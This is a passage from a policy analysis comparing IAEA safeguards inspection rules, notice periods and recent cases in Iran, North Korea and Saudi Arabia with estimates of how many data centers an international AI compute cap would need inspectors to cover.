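The formulas in INFCIRC/153 apply to each facility separately, but under its state-level approach the IAEA now plans its effort for a state as a whole. This gives it no new rights, because paragraph 6 of INFCIRC/153 already calls for it to concentrate on material from which someone could readily make a weapon and to do as little as possible elsewhere. The IAEA (2014) repeated the point when it explained the approach to its members.

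The IAEA estimates how quickly a state could obtain material for a weapon by routes such as removing plutonium from a declared store, misusing a declared enrichment plant or building a secret one. To make the estimates comparable, experts from 13 countries and the European Commission helped the agency define a model secret plant with standard processing times. The agency classes a route as near-term if it would take two years or less, medium-term if between two and five, and long-term if five or more.

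The specialists responsible for each state then set a goal for how likely the agency should be to detect each route. The goal is higher for short routes and for routes that involve separated plutonium, highly enriched uranium, or the processes that make them. Each step on a route gets its own target, which determines what inspectors check and how often. One visit can serve several targets, and inspectors can combine visits to plants that are close together. For steps a state might take in secret, the agency relies on complementary access and on analysis at headquarters.

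A reactor in a state with no enrichment or reprocessing should need less attention than an identical reactor in a state that has both, because anyone who stole spent fuel would still have to build a plant to extract the plutonium, and the IAEA would have time to notice. In 2019, power reactors in India and Pakistan averaged about 22 person-days of inspection, against five in the states where the agency had concluded that all nuclear material was in peaceful use. The comparison is imperfect because the older agreements with India and Pakistan follow different rules and their reactors may be of different types.

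By June 2025 the IAEA had applied the latest version of this method to 45 states, and it reported a "very limited" effect on the overall number of field activities. The expected number stayed the same or fell in almost all of these states, and a few needed a limited increase. This is limited evidence of efficiency, because the agency had to keep the work within its existing resources and the result covers the number of activities, not their length. It does show that inspectors can move their effort from one facility to another without a larger staff.

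The equivalent for a compute cap would be to sort data centers by how quickly their owners could use them to break the rules. A few of the largest clusters might need something like the attention that Iran's enrichment plants received, while inspectors could visit the many smaller sites only occasionally and at random. The number of inspectors needed would then depend on how many sites fall into each category.

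Facilities with more sensitive material generally get more inspection time, but the five recognized nuclear-weapon states are a large exception. In 2019 they offered the IAEA 400 facilities, and it selected 11. Inspections in the five states took 392 person-days, about 6% of the world total, including 200 person-days in the United Kingdom. The IAEA selected only one of the 273 facilities on the United States' list and spent 11 person-days there.

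## Where may IAEA inspectors go, and how much notice must they give?

IAEA inspectors may visit a state's declared nuclear facilities, usually with between one day's and one week's notice. If the state has also accepted the Additional Protocol, they may enter many other places on 24 hours' notice, or on two hours' notice if they are already at the site. Even then, they may not go wherever they like. These rules affect staffing because they determine which doubts inspectors can settle with a visit and which ones analysts must work on from headquarters.

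### Routine inspections

*The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (IAEA, 1972) sets out the terms of INFCIRC/153, which give inspectors their widest access at the beginning. A state first reports all its nuclear material. Inspectors on ad hoc visits may then go wherever that report or their own inspections indicate that there is material, while the state and the IAEA settle detailed rules for each facility.

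Once those rules are in place, inspectors on routine visits have access only to the facility's records and its "strategic points". These are places, chosen using the plant's design information, where inspectors can measure material or monitor it with cameras and seals. At a reactor, they might include the fuel stores and the reactor hall but not the offices.

At the strategic points, inspectors may make their own measurements, watch the operator take samples, keep duplicate samples and check the instruments. They may not operate any equipment or give orders to the plant's staff. The state may send officials along, as long as they don't delay the inspectors.

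The agreement also protects commercial secrets. A state can have the IAEA study sensitive drawings on the state's own premises, so that no copies go to Vienna. It can also ask the agency to treat a secret step in a process as a separate accounting area. Inspectors can then compare what enters that step with what leaves it, without learning how it works.

How much notice the IAEA must give depends on the purpose of the visit and the sensitivity of the material. The last two rows of the table come from the Additional Protocol, and the others come from INFCIRC/153.

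| Type of visit | Where inspectors may go | Minimum notice |
|---|---|---|
| Ad hoc inspection of a state's first declaration | Wherever the declaration or earlier inspections indicate nuclear material | One week |
| Ad hoc inspection of an international shipment | The place the state has named | 24 hours |
| Design check | The facility | One week |
| Routine inspection of a plant or sealed store with plutonium, or uranium enriched above 5% | Strategic points and records | 24 hours |
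| Routine inspection of any other facility, including power reactors | Strategic points and records | One week |
| Unannounced routine inspection | Strategic points and records | None |
| Special inspection | Places agreed with the state | As soon as possible after consultations |
| Complementary access | Places listed in the protocol, or others the IAEA names | 24 hours |
| Complementary access during another visit to the same site | Any place on the site | Two hours, or less in exceptional cases |

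The IAEA has to name the inspectors, the facilities and the dates in its notice. If the inspectors are coming from abroad, it also has to tell the state when and where they will arrive. A week's notice does little to weaken inspections at a power reactor, because cameras and seals cover the time between visits and an operator would struggle to replace a missing fuel assembly within days.

Paragraph 84 lets the IAEA make some routine inspections without notice, on the principle of random sampling, but sets no percentage. The agency still has to take the plant's operating program into account and, where practicable, tell the state the general periods in which it expects to inspect. Random visits save staff time because an operator who doesn't know the date has to keep the accounts in order all year, even if inspectors come only once. But an inspector who needs a new visa for each trip can hardly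 arrive unannounced, so the method works best when inspectors live nearby or hold long-term visas.

### Design checks

A state has to describe each facility to the IAEA before nuclear material arrives there. The description covers the facility's layout, its nominal capacity and how material moves through it. The state also has to report later changes that matter for safeguards. Inspectors may visit to check that the facility matches the description.

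The detailed rules determine how early the description is due. The original version normally required it at least 180 days before the first nuclear material arrived, by which time a large plant could be nearly finished. Under a later version, modified Code 3.1, the state must send the first information as soon as it decides to build. According to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions* (2026), a June report on Iran, Iran is the only state with significant nuclear activities and a comprehensive agreement that does not apply the later version. Iran stopped applying it in February 2021 and has since announced new reactors without sending the agency early design information.

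In 13 states, an old form of the small quantities protocol suspends even the IAEA's basic right to carry out checks, along with the state's duty to submit an initial report. The IAEA has stopped drawing conclusions about these states because it has too little information. Another 86 states have a revised form that suspends neither.

### Special inspections

The IAEA may ask for a special inspection if a state reports an unusual event, such as a possible loss of material, or if the agency finds the state's information and explanations inadequate. A special inspection adds to the routine allowance of inspection time and can take inspectors beyond the strategic points, including to places the state has never declared.

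The state and the IAEA must first consult, and inspectors get the additional access "in agreement with the State". If the two cannot agree, the dispute can go to the IAEA's Board of Governors, which has 35 member states, or to arbitration. If the matter is essential and urgent, the Board can call on the state to act without delay. If the Board finds that the agency cannot verify that nuclear material has stayed in peaceful use, it can report the state to the UN Security Council, but none of these steps gets inspectors inside if the state keeps refusing.

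The IAEA has rarely used this power. In 1992 Romania's new government invited a special inspection to investigate undeclared work by its predecessor. In February 1993 the agency asked to inspect two sites at Yongbyon, North Korea's main nuclear complex, where it suspected undeclared nuclear waste. North Korea refused, and a month later announced it would leave the NPT. The Board reported the case to the Security Council, but the inspection never took place.

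A request for a special inspection amounts to a public accusation, and a refusal forces the Board to choose between escalating and backing down. The Additional Protocol now gives the agency a less confrontational way to enter undeclared places in most countries. But in a state without a protocol in force, a special inspection is still the only kind the IAEA can demand at an undeclared location.

### A state's right to refuse an inspector

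The IAEA can send an inspector to a state only after the state has accepted that person by name. The Director General sends the person's name, nationality, grade and qualifications, and the state has 30 days to answer. The state can later withdraw its acceptance without giving a reason. The agency then has to propose someone else. If repeated refusals hinder inspections, the Director General can take the matter to the Board.

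Iran used this right in September 2023, when it withdrew its acceptance of several of the IAEA's most experienced inspectors there. The agency conceded that the agreement formally allowed the withdrawal but protested that losing these inspectors seriously damaged its work. An inspectorate therefore needs more people cleared for each country than it plans to send, particularly if few of its staff know the technology involved.

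The Additional Protocol makes it a little harder for a state to object to an inspector. A state that does not reject an inspector within three months of hearing that the Board has approved the appointment is considered to have accepted it. The state must also, within a month of a request, issue a visa that allows repeated entry for at least a year. Under INFCIRC/153, it only has to issue visas "as quickly as possible".

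### What states declare under the Additional Protocol

The IAEA Board approved the model text of the Additional Protocol, INFCIRC/540, in May 1997. According to the Arms Control Association's *Trump Adds Conditions to U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Cooperation Deal*, the protocol followed secret nuclear programs in Iraq and North Korea that exposed gaps in the older system. An IAEA booklet describes the protocol's main aim as providing assurance about possible undeclared activities as well as declared ones.

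INFCIRC/153 deals mostly with nuclear material and the facilities that hold it. It does not apply safeguards to mining or ore processing, and it does not ask for a list of factories that make nuclear equipment. The protocol asks for much of this missing information, including:

- a description and map of every building on each nuclear site, including those with no nuclear material
- government-backed research on the nuclear fuel cycle that does not use nuclear material
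- factories that make sensitive items, such as parts for the centrifuges that enrich uranium
- uranium mines, ore-processing plants and certain stocks of uranium, thorium and waste
- exports of specified equipment, and imports if the IAEA asks about them

According to the Congressional Research Service (2017), states must also describe their government-approved general plans for the fuel cycle over the next ten years. A state has 180 days to make its first declaration and then updates most of it every May.

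These declarations make a secret program harder to hide because the state has to keep its reports on many linked activities consistent. If it declares a factory that makes centrifuge parts but no plant that uses them, analysts can ask about the mismatch before any inspector travels.

### Complementary access

According to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2021), inspectors use complementary access to assure the absence of undeclared nuclear material and to resolve questions about what a state has declared. The location determines which purpose applies and what inspectors may do there.

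| Place | When the IAEA may ask for access | What inspectors may do on arrival |
|---|---|---|
| Any place on a declared nuclear site | Selectively, to make sure that nothing there is undeclared | Look around, take environmental samples, measure radiation, attach seals |
| Mines, ore-processing plants and certain other declared holdings | Selectively, for the same purpose | Look around, count and measure material, take samples, examine records |
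| Closed-down facilities | To confirm that they are out of use | The same as on a nuclear site |
| Declared equipment factories and research sites without nuclear material | To resolve a question or inconsistency | Look around, take environmental samples, measure radiation, examine production and shipping records |
| Any other place the IAEA names | To resolve a question or inconsistency | Take environmental samples, then look around and measure radiation if the samples do not settle the question |

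The IAEA must give written notice with its reasons and a list of what the inspectors intend to do. Inspectors come during normal working hours unless the state agrees otherwise, and state officials may go with them. If the agency has a question or has found an inconsistency, it must normally let the state explain before asking for a visit. It can skip this step if the delay would defeat the purpose of the visit, but it still may not draw a conclusion until the state has had a chance to answer.

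The two-hour rule applies only when inspectors are already at a site for an inspection or a design check. They can then ask to see, for example, a workshop next to the reactor they came to inspect. Two hours gives an operator little time to remove equipment and clean the room. An operator with 24 hours could do more, although traces of nuclear material are hard to remove completely.

Inspectors have a limited right to visit places that the state has not declared. They may ask to enter "any location specified by the Agency", initially to collect dust and other samples. If the state is unable to let them in, it must make every reasonable effort, without delay, to satisfy the agency at a neighboring location or by other means. Access to a neighboring location is useful for checking nuclear work because particles spread beyond the building, but it would be of little help in checking an activity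 that leaves no such traces, such as computing.

INFCIRC/540 also provides for sampling over wide areas, which could help inspectors who don't know where to look. The IAEA may do this only after the Board approves the technique and the procedures and the agency consults the state.

### The bar on systematic checking

Under Article 4 of INFCIRC/540, the IAEA may not "mechanistically or systematically" seek to verify the additional declarations, so it cannot work through a state's list of buildings one by one or give each a yearly quota of visits. It can visit selected buildings on a nuclear site without a specific suspicion, but it can visit an equipment factory only to resolve a question or an inconsistency.

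The states that negotiated the protocol did not want to add routine inspections to those they already had. The bar on routine inspections keeps the number of visits low, and visits are hard to predict because they follow no schedule. But inspectors never see most of the places on the lists, so the system depends heavily on how well analysts choose which ones to visit.

This makes complementary access hard to include in a staffing formula. INFCIRC/153 sets a ceiling in person-days for each type of facility, but INFCIRC/540 has no equivalent. The number of visits depends on how many questions arise that the state does not answer convincingly on paper.

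### Managed access

Under Article 7, a state can ask for managed access to stop the spread of knowledge that would help someone make nuclear weapons, to meet safety or security requirements, or to protect commercial secrets. Its officials might cover equipment, switch off screens or choose the route inspectors take through a building. The state can tell the IAEA in advance where it expects to use such measures.

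No arrangement may prevent the agency from doing what it must to give credible assurance that the location has no undeclared nuclear material or activities. A state may cover a control panel with a sheet, for example, if inspectors can still take their samples, but it may not close off the only room in question.

INFCIRC/540 doesn't specify how much inspectors need to see in a particular room, so the IAEA and the state have to work that out, sometimes on the day of the visit. Managed access probably works best when inspectors have a narrow question. A swab, for example, can show whether someone has handled enriched uranium without revealing much about a machine's design, which is a large part of why both sides accept managed access.

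### How many states accept the protocol, and how often inspectors use it

On June 30, 2025, 144 of the 191 states with safeguards agreements had a protocol in force, according to the IAEA. Of the 144, 138 have comprehensive agreements, and the other six are the five recognized nuclear-weapon states and India. The 47 states without one in force include Argentina and Brazil, which both have enrichment programs, as well as Iran and Saudi Arabia.

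Inspectors made 140 complementary accesses in 2017 and 183 in 2018. Even 183 is little more than one visit a year for each state that now has a protocol, compared with roughly 3,000 field activities of all kinds. If each visit took two inspectors one day, 183 visits would use 366 person-days. Inspectors averaged about 25 person-days of inspection each in 2019, with the rest of their field time going to travel, rest and other visits. At that rate, the visits would take up a year's inspection time for about 15 inspectors. Long journeys for a single short visit could raise that number.

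These figures are small partly because analysts at headquarters settle many doubts by asking the state about them. The low number of visits is therefore a poor measure of the work that goes into looking for undeclared activities.

### The nuclear-weapon states

The five recognized nuclear-weapon states do not have to accept safeguards on all their nuclear material. Under their voluntary offer agreements, the IAEA may inspect only the facilities it selects from each state's list. Inspectors' rights at a selected plant are similar to those under INFCIRC/153.

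The state controls which facilities are on the list. Under its 2018 agreement, the UK agrees to keep its list up to date but may remove a facility at any time for national security reasons if it gives the IAEA advance notice (UK government, 2018). An inspectorate cannot reliably detect cheating if the party it inspects can remove sites from the list. The voluntary offers serve other purposes, such as showing that civilian industries in the weapon states accept some of the same burdens as their competitors.

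All five nuclear-weapon states also have Additional Protocols, but their contents differ greatly. The US protocol, in force since 2009, contains the articles of the Model Additional Protocol, including complementary access. But the United States can exclude activities of direct national security significance, and the places and information connected with them, and can use managed access to protect them. China's protocol, in force since 2002, is much narrower. It mainly requires China to report its nuclear exports to, and nuclear cooperation with, states without nuclear weapons.

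The United States also signed to show that it would not put other states at a commercial disadvantage. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee later called the signature a significant factor in many states' early acceptance of the protocol.

U.S. law also requires the federal government to give a site's owner or operator written notice before complementary access can take place, according to the statute's text on the legal database CounselStack. The government must give notice as soon as possible after hearing from the IAEA, and may post the notice at the location if it cannot be delivered. If the owner refuses consent, the government can seek an administrative search warrant. For inspectors to arrive on time, all of this must happen within the notice period.

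### Iran since June 2025

Iran has a comprehensive agreement but no protocol in force. It signed a protocol in 2003 and applied it provisionally until 2006, then again under the 2015 nuclear deal. It stopped in February 2021, and the IAEA has had no complementary access there since. The IAEA is still entitled to the access that INFCIRC/153 gives, but Iran has been withholding most of that too.

Iran has declared 22 nuclear facilities and one location outside facilities. The Israeli and US attacks in June 2025 affected seven that had contained nuclear material, as well as an unfinished reactor. The IAEA withdrew its inspectors for safety reasons, and on July 2 Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation. In September Iran and the IAEA agreed in Cairo on procedures for resuming inspections. According to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*, inspectors returned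 to undamaged facilities such as the Bushehr reactor, but not to the damaged ones. On November 20 the IAEA Board adopted a resolution demanding full compliance, and Iran declared the Cairo agreement terminated the same day.

New attacks by the United States and Israel on February 28, 2026 halted all field work. It resumed only at the Bushehr nuclear power plant, which inspectors visited on June 1–3. Later that month, days after a memorandum on ending the war was signed, IAEA Director General Rafael Grossi announced that inspections in Iran would go ahead, according to Reuters' *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections* (2026). Inspectors returned to Bushehr on September 12–15, but inspections did not resume elsewhere in Iran.

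The Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed while it is under threat* (2026) reports that in November Iran told the agency that talks on monitoring could not proceed under threat of further attack. Bushehr is the only facility inspected since February 2026. The story says this has been the case since June 2025, but inspectors visited other undamaged facilities between those dates.

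At an IAEA Board meeting on November 19, the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*). Ten days later, Iran's nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, repeated that inspectors could not see the attacked facilities until the IAEA condemned the attacks (quoted in Rahman 2026, *Iran's Nuclear Standoff*).

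The most serious gap concerns 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched up to 60%, close to weapons grade. IAEA guidelines call for monthly checks on such material, but inspectors have not been able to verify it since the June 2025 attacks. Satellite images showed regular vehicle traffic near the entrance to a tunnel complex at Isfahan where Iran had stored some of the uranium. The agency asked to inspect the tunnels in February 2026, without success.

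Iran also declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan on June 12, 2025. Inspectors planned to visit the next day, but the bombing began that morning. They still do not know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material, according to the confidential IAEA report quoted in Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Inspectors can hardly use their right to check a plant's design when a country declares the plant late and without a precise location.

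Iran argues that the attacks made normal safeguards "legally untenable and materially impracticable". INFCIRC/153 allows a state to restrict access in unusual circumstances, but the state and the agency must promptly make arrangements that let inspectors do their job, and the Director General must report each arrangement to the Board. The IAEA holds that nothing permits a state to suspend the agreement. Iran's security concern is real, since its declared sites have been struck, and a state may reasonably fear that information from inspections will help attackers choose the next targets.

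The IAEA has told member states that it is ready to resume work in Iran at short notice. Hiring more inspectors would not help, because the agency already has people who could go.

Such a gap can last for years. The IAEA has had no access to North Korea since 2009, when the country expelled its inspectors, and relies mainly on satellite images. It still reported in November 2026 that North Korea had extended an enrichment plant at Yongbyon, according to *IAEA chief praises US-Saudi nuclear deal despite inspection gaps*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post. But inspectors cannot use images of a building to account for the material inside.

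### The planned US-Saudi deal

Saudi Arabia recently moved to full inspections under its comprehensive agreement by giving up its small quantities protocol, but it has not accepted the Additional Protocol. A planned nuclear cooperation agreement with the United States, which President Trump sent to Congress on August 24, 2026, does not require it to, according to the Arms Control Association's *The U.S.-Saudi Agreement for Civil Nuclear Cooperation* (2026). The agreement includes a way Saudi Arabia could enrich uranium to as much as 20%.

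In September, Murphy (2026) quoted Grossi as saying that for sensitive activities such as enrichment the IAEA would have powers "very, very similar" to those in an Additional Protocol. The notice periods in the safeguards text that the two governments later sent to the Board support his description. Inspectors would get access to any place on a "covered site" with two hours' notice if they were already on such a site, and 24 hours' notice otherwise.

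Unlike the protocol, the text would allow inspectors to make short-notice visits only to declared sites. The Arms Control Association expects the arrangement to cover only a limited number of places where the United States and Saudi Arabia work together. Saudi Arabia would have to keep enrichment and reprocessing on covered sites, but short-notice access to declared sites would not let inspectors check whether such work was happening elsewhere.

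Grossi called the result "very satisfactory" for this agreement but acknowledged that the Additional Protocol provides more access. Reuters notes that he is also a candidate for UN secretary-general and needs the United States at least not to oppose him. As of November 18, the deal still awaited approval by US lawmakers. If it takes effect without a protocol, the IAEA will be able to demand entry to an undeclared site in Saudi Arabia only through a special inspection.

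## How many data centers would a compute cap cover?

A cap aimed at training runs of 10^26 operations would cover roughly 300 data centers, and one aimed at 10^24 operations would cover roughly 2,200. The strictest published proposal would initially cover perhaps 9,000 locations, then require owners to move their chips into far fewer. These are middle estimates with wide margins because nobody has a complete list of the places that hold AI chips.

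### From operations to chips

A cap on training runs is a number of operations, but inspectors visit buildings. The link between the two is the number of chips that a run needs:

*chips needed = operations ÷ (seconds × operations per second that each chip achieves)*

If an H100 averages half its peak of 10^15 operations a second, it does about 3.9 × 10^21 operations in 90 days (7.78 million seconds). A 90-day run of 10^26 operations would then need about 25,700 chips.

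| Operations in the run | H100s needed for a 90-day run | H100s needed for a one-year run |
|---|---|---|
| 10^26 | 25,700 | 6,300 |
| 10^25 | 2,600 | 630 |
| 10^24 | 260 | 63 |

A developer who can wait a year instead of 90 days needs only a quarter as many chips. The chip count also depends on the number format. The H100's peak of 10^15 operations per second is for 16-bit numbers, but Epoch AI, a research group that compiles data on AI computing, believes most of the largest training runs now use 8-bit numbers, which the chip processes twice as fast. At that speed, 12,900 H100s could complete 10^26 operations in 90 days.

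The estimates below use the 90-day, 16-bit figures, so they are more likely to leave out sites that matter than to include sites that don't.

### The largest AI campuses

Epoch has the best public list of large AI sites. It covers 99 data centers, whose computing equipment can draw 15.7 gigawatts. With cooling and other overhead, the total is 20.4 gigawatts, nearly twice New York City's peak demand.

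The largest data center by computing capacity is SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, with the equivalent of about 1,475,000 H100s. OpenAI's Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, has about 1,019,000, and the fifth-largest site, a Microsoft campus in Atlanta, has 769,000. If a single run could use all of Colossus 2 at half its peak speed, it would reach 10^26 operations in less than two days.

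Epoch counts a group of buildings as one data center if they are close together, usually within 10 kilometers, and share an operator or hardware owner. An inspectorate using this definition could record a campus of eight buildings as one site, so the number of sites can understate the inspection work.

Epoch AI estimates that its list covers 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. In September, the list had 86 sites and covered 44%, according to Epoch's *AI data centers*. The 13 sites added since then barely raised the share because the world total was also growing.

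Epoch finds sites through satellite images, building permits and news reports, but warns that it misses many below 100 megawatts. Sites that small can still hold enough chips to matter for a compute cap. Globaia (2026), which published a copy of Epoch's site data in September, lists a CoreWeave data center in Dalton, Georgia, that holds the equivalent of about 32,000 H100s but draws only 28 megawatts. At that ratio, a 100-megawatt site could hold the equivalent of about 115,000 H100s, more than four times the number needed for a 90-day run of 10^26 operations.

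Nearly every site in the September copy would exceed the 25,700 threshold once complete. The apparent exception is a cluster of about 11,500 H100-equivalents in part of a shared building in Atlanta. An agreement would have to specify whether a declared site means the whole building or only the rooms with the chips, since the other tenants might object to inspections.

Sites also grow quickly. In August 2024 the largest was a Google data center with about 80,000 H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI. Since then, a cluster of 25,700 has gone from a third of the size of the largest site to less than 2%. Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* shows the estimate for Abilene doubling from 509,000 to 1,019,000 between October 28 and November 1, 2026. An inventory that inspectors checked in mid-October would have been badly out of date two weeks later.

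### Smaller clusters and ordinary data centers

Public counts are less complete for smaller clusters. Epoch used to maintain a separate list of over 500 GPU clusters, which are groups of AI chips on one campus. Clusters built after 2024 had to have at least 1,000 H100-equivalents to be included. Epoch AI's *GPU Clusters Documentation* (2025) estimates that the list covered 10% to 20% of the world's computing power in GPU clusters as of early 2025. It covered less than 4% of Google's own chips and about 2% of those that Nvidia designed for sale in China.

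Dividing 500 by 15% gives about 3,300 clusters, but this count is unreliable. The list includes planned and decommissioned systems, and a cluster that expands by more than 20% gets a new entry. Some older entries are also much smaller than 1,000 H100s, because the minimum size for inclusion used to rise with the size of the largest cluster. But the missing clusters are probably smaller than the listed ones, so there could be more of them than this estimate implies. The result still suggests that clusters of this size number in the low thousands at most.

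Synergy Research Group's *Hyperscale Operators to Account for 67% of all Data Center Capacity* counts 1,360 large data centers run by cloud and internet companies at the end of 2025, with almost 800 more on the way. These "hyperscale" sites had 48% of all data center capacity, but many of them mainly serve websites, store files or run business software. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* cites a 2024 estimate that more than 80% of data center electricity went to work other than AI. That share has probably fallen since.

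The number of data centers of all kinds is much larger. DC Hub's *Data Center Facilities Directory* lists 18,121, including some not yet built. Scher and Thiergart cite a 2023 estimate of about 500 sites above 10 megawatts and tens of thousands in total. If an agreement covered data centers in general, inspectors would spend most of their time in buildings that contain no AI chips. Scher and Thiergart therefore recommend tracking the chips, which come from fewer than 20 factories, as well as looking for suspicious buildings. Inspectors would still need a list of sites, but a chip register would show which of the 18,000 they could leave off.

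### How many chips there are

The number of chips in the world limits the number of large sites. *Largest AI Data Center*, an Epoch analysis from June 2026, put the global stock at 20.2 million H100-equivalents on March 31. Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity doubles every 7 months, Epoch research finds* reports that capacity has grown by a factor of 3.3 a year since 2022. At that rate, the stock would have reached about 45 million by early December.

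Epoch's site data lead to a similar estimate. The sites in the September copy held about 13.9 million H100-equivalents. If that was 44% of the total, the world had about 32 million then and should have about 43 million now. The agreement is only mildly reassuring, since both results rely on Epoch's estimates of chip sales.

According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, most of those estimates could be about 1.5 times too high or too low. They count delivered chips, including some not yet installed and some no longer in use, but leave out smaller manufacturers. A round figure of 40 million is reasonable for chips in use.

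If owners spread 40 million H100-equivalents across sites of exactly 25,700 each, there would be about 1,560 sites. The real number must be much lower, because the five largest sites alone hold almost five million.

### Low, middle and high counts

If Epoch's 99 sites hold 46% of a stock of 40 million H100-equivalents, they have about 18.4 million, and the other 21.6 million are at sites Epoch does not list. The number of unlisted sites depends on their sizes, and no public source gives that distribution.

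The table below assumes that 75% of the unlisted capacity is in sites above 25,700 (average 75,000). It assumes another 18% is in sites between 2,600 and 25,700 (average 8,000), 5% in sites between 260 and 2,600 (average 800), and 2% in locations between 16 and 260 (average 65). For the top row, 75% of the 21.6 million unlisted is 16.2 million, which would fill 216 sites of 75,000. Adding Epoch's 99 sites gives 315, or about 300.

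The low and high counts use the two ends of Epoch's confidence interval for the share of the world's capacity that its list covers. If the list covers 79%, 4.9 million H100-equivalents are outside it, and if it covers 30%, about 43 million are.

| Smallest site covered (H100-equivalents) | Training run it could complete in 90 days | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25,700 | 10^26 operations | 150 | 300 | 500 |
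| 2,600 | 10^25 operations | 250 | 800 | 1,500 |
| 260 | 10^24 operations | 550 | 2,200 | 4,200 |
| 16 | 6 × 10^22 operations | 2,000 | 9,000 | 17,000 |

The top row is the most reliable, since Epoch has identified a third of the sites in its middle count by name. The bottom row is little more than a guess. If the smallest locations held 4% of the unlisted capacity instead of 2%, its middle count would rise from 9,000 to more than 15,000. Universities, hospitals and ordinary companies own small numbers of AI chips, and nobody publishes a count of them.

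A cap at 10^25 operations would probably cover fewer data centers than the IAEA's 1,320 locations, and a cap at 10^24 would probably cover more.

The table treats each site separately, but a developer could spread one run over several sites. If a state split a run of 10^26 operations among twenty data centers, with the 30% overhead that Scher and Thiergart assume, each would need about 1,700 H100s. To prevent this, an agreement would have to cover sites less than a tenth of the size given in the top row, and the middle count would rise from 300 to between 800 and 2,200.

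### Where the sites are

Most of the capacity is in the United States. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) puts about three-quarters of the total performance of the AI supercomputers in its database there and 15% in China, but the database covers Chinese systems poorly, so China's true share could be higher. Capacity is less concentrated across hyperscale data centers of all kinds. At the end of 2024 the United States had 54% of it, and Europe and China had about 15% each, according to Synergy Research Group's *Hyperscale Data Center Count Hits 1,136* (2025).

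Ownership is also concentrated. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. Chinese companies had about 1.16 million H100-equivalents at that time, according to New York Times figures quoted in *Weekly*, a post in a chip industry newsletter. That would be less than 8% of the world total, which Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put at more than 15 million in January 2026.

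If the US has between 54% and 75% of sites, it has about 160 to 225 of the 300 in the top row. China would have about 25 to 45. Its share of sites is probably higher than its share of capacity, because its data centers are smaller. Epoch estimates that Huawei's site at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 81,000 H100-equivalents, about a twentieth of Colossus 2.

China's sites may take longer to inspect than their capacity suggests if inspectors count individual chips. Epoch estimates that Huawei's site at Wuhu has about 173,000 chips of four kinds, with a total capacity equivalent to 53,000 H100s. Anthropic's Lake Mariner site has more than five times that capacity with only about 126,000 chips, all of one kind.

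These location figures are uncertain. Epoch cut its estimate for Wuhu from 97,000 to 53,000 in five days. Its site list is also mostly American, although it accepts smaller sites in other countries to balance its coverage. Many data centers rent out their chips, so their users may be in a different country. This matters for a per-country cap but not for the number of inspectors, who have to go wherever the chips are.

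### The 16-chip limit

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an online version of a proposal by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), sets the strictest published threshold, allowing at most 16 H100-equivalents of unmonitored chips. Any larger holding would be a "covered chip cluster" if the chips are in one place, are connected by fast links, or work together on a task. The owner would have to keep it in a facility that the state has declared to a new inspecting body, the International Superintelligence Agency.

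In 2025, 16 H100s cost about $500,000, so few individuals would own enough to be affected. But a company could easily exceed the limit with one standard server, which holds eight of Nvidia's newer B300 chips. Epoch counts each B300 as about 2.5 H100s, so the server would count as about 20.

Sixteen H100s running at half their peak speed would take about four years to reach 10^24 operations, where the draft's ban begins, or two years with 8-bit numbers. A developer could therefore hardly break the ban on an unmonitored cluster. The same chips could reach 10^22 operations in about two weeks. The draft requires developers to report runs above that level in advance, so a developer could easily break the reporting rule on a small cluster.

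The draft would also reduce the number of sites inspectors have to visit. States would have 120 days to find all their covered clusters and move them into declared facilities. They could not keep chips in more places than the agency could monitor, and they would have to consolidate further if the agency asked. Inspectors should also be able to travel to each cluster within 12 hours from an airport with scheduled international flights.

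Consolidation could greatly shorten the list of sites because the smallest ones hold little of the capacity. In the middle estimate, about 8,000 locations have between 16 and 2,600 H100-equivalents each, for a total of about 1.5 million, roughly the capacity of Colossus 2. Moving those chips into existing large data centers would cut the list from about 9,000 sites to about 800. If all chips had to be at sites with more than 25,700 H100-equivalents, the list would fall to about 300.

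Finding room for these chips would be difficult. Scher and Thiergart estimate that 5,000 H100s need about 6 megawatts, so 1.5 million would need about 1,800 megawatts, more than Colossus 2 can draw. Older chips use more electricity for the same work, and few data centers have that much power to spare. Owners could still use their chips remotely, as cloud customers already do, but some would have good reasons to refuse, such as medical data rules or military secrecy. Scher and Thiergart suggest starting well before any treaty to persuade universities and small companies, using tax incentives or help with infrastructure.

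Moving the chips would also add to the agency's work in its first 120 days, when inspectors would have to check inventories, accompany national officials during transfers and examine records of who had handled the chips. The IAEA's introductory course alone takes six months, so a new agency would need trained staff before the treaty took effect or would have to borrow them from governments.

MIRI describes its numbers as guesses that need further study. The head of the agency could change the 16-chip limit immediately if waiting would create a security risk. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the agency's Executive Council approved it. Halving the limit could add thousands of locations to the list almost at once.

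The number of sites also depends on what counts as an AI chip. The draft's definition includes hardware that people can adapt for AI, even if its makers designed it for something else. Scher and Thiergart warn that if developers learned to pool gaming chips for a large run, monitoring might have to extend to consumers' computers. They expect whistleblowers or intelligence agencies to notice such a scheme.

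### Why the threshold may have to fall

A fixed cap weakens as training becomes more efficient. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, a developer could match a model trained with 10^26 operations today using one thirty-sixth as many in two years. That would take about 700 H100s running for 90 days, compared with 25,700 today.

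Scher and Thiergart cite an older estimate of about threefold a year. At that rate the developer would still need about 2,900 H100s after two years. To cover every site that could train such a model, the inspectorate would need enough staff for about 800 sites at the slower rate and well over 1,000 at the faster one, even if nobody built another data center.

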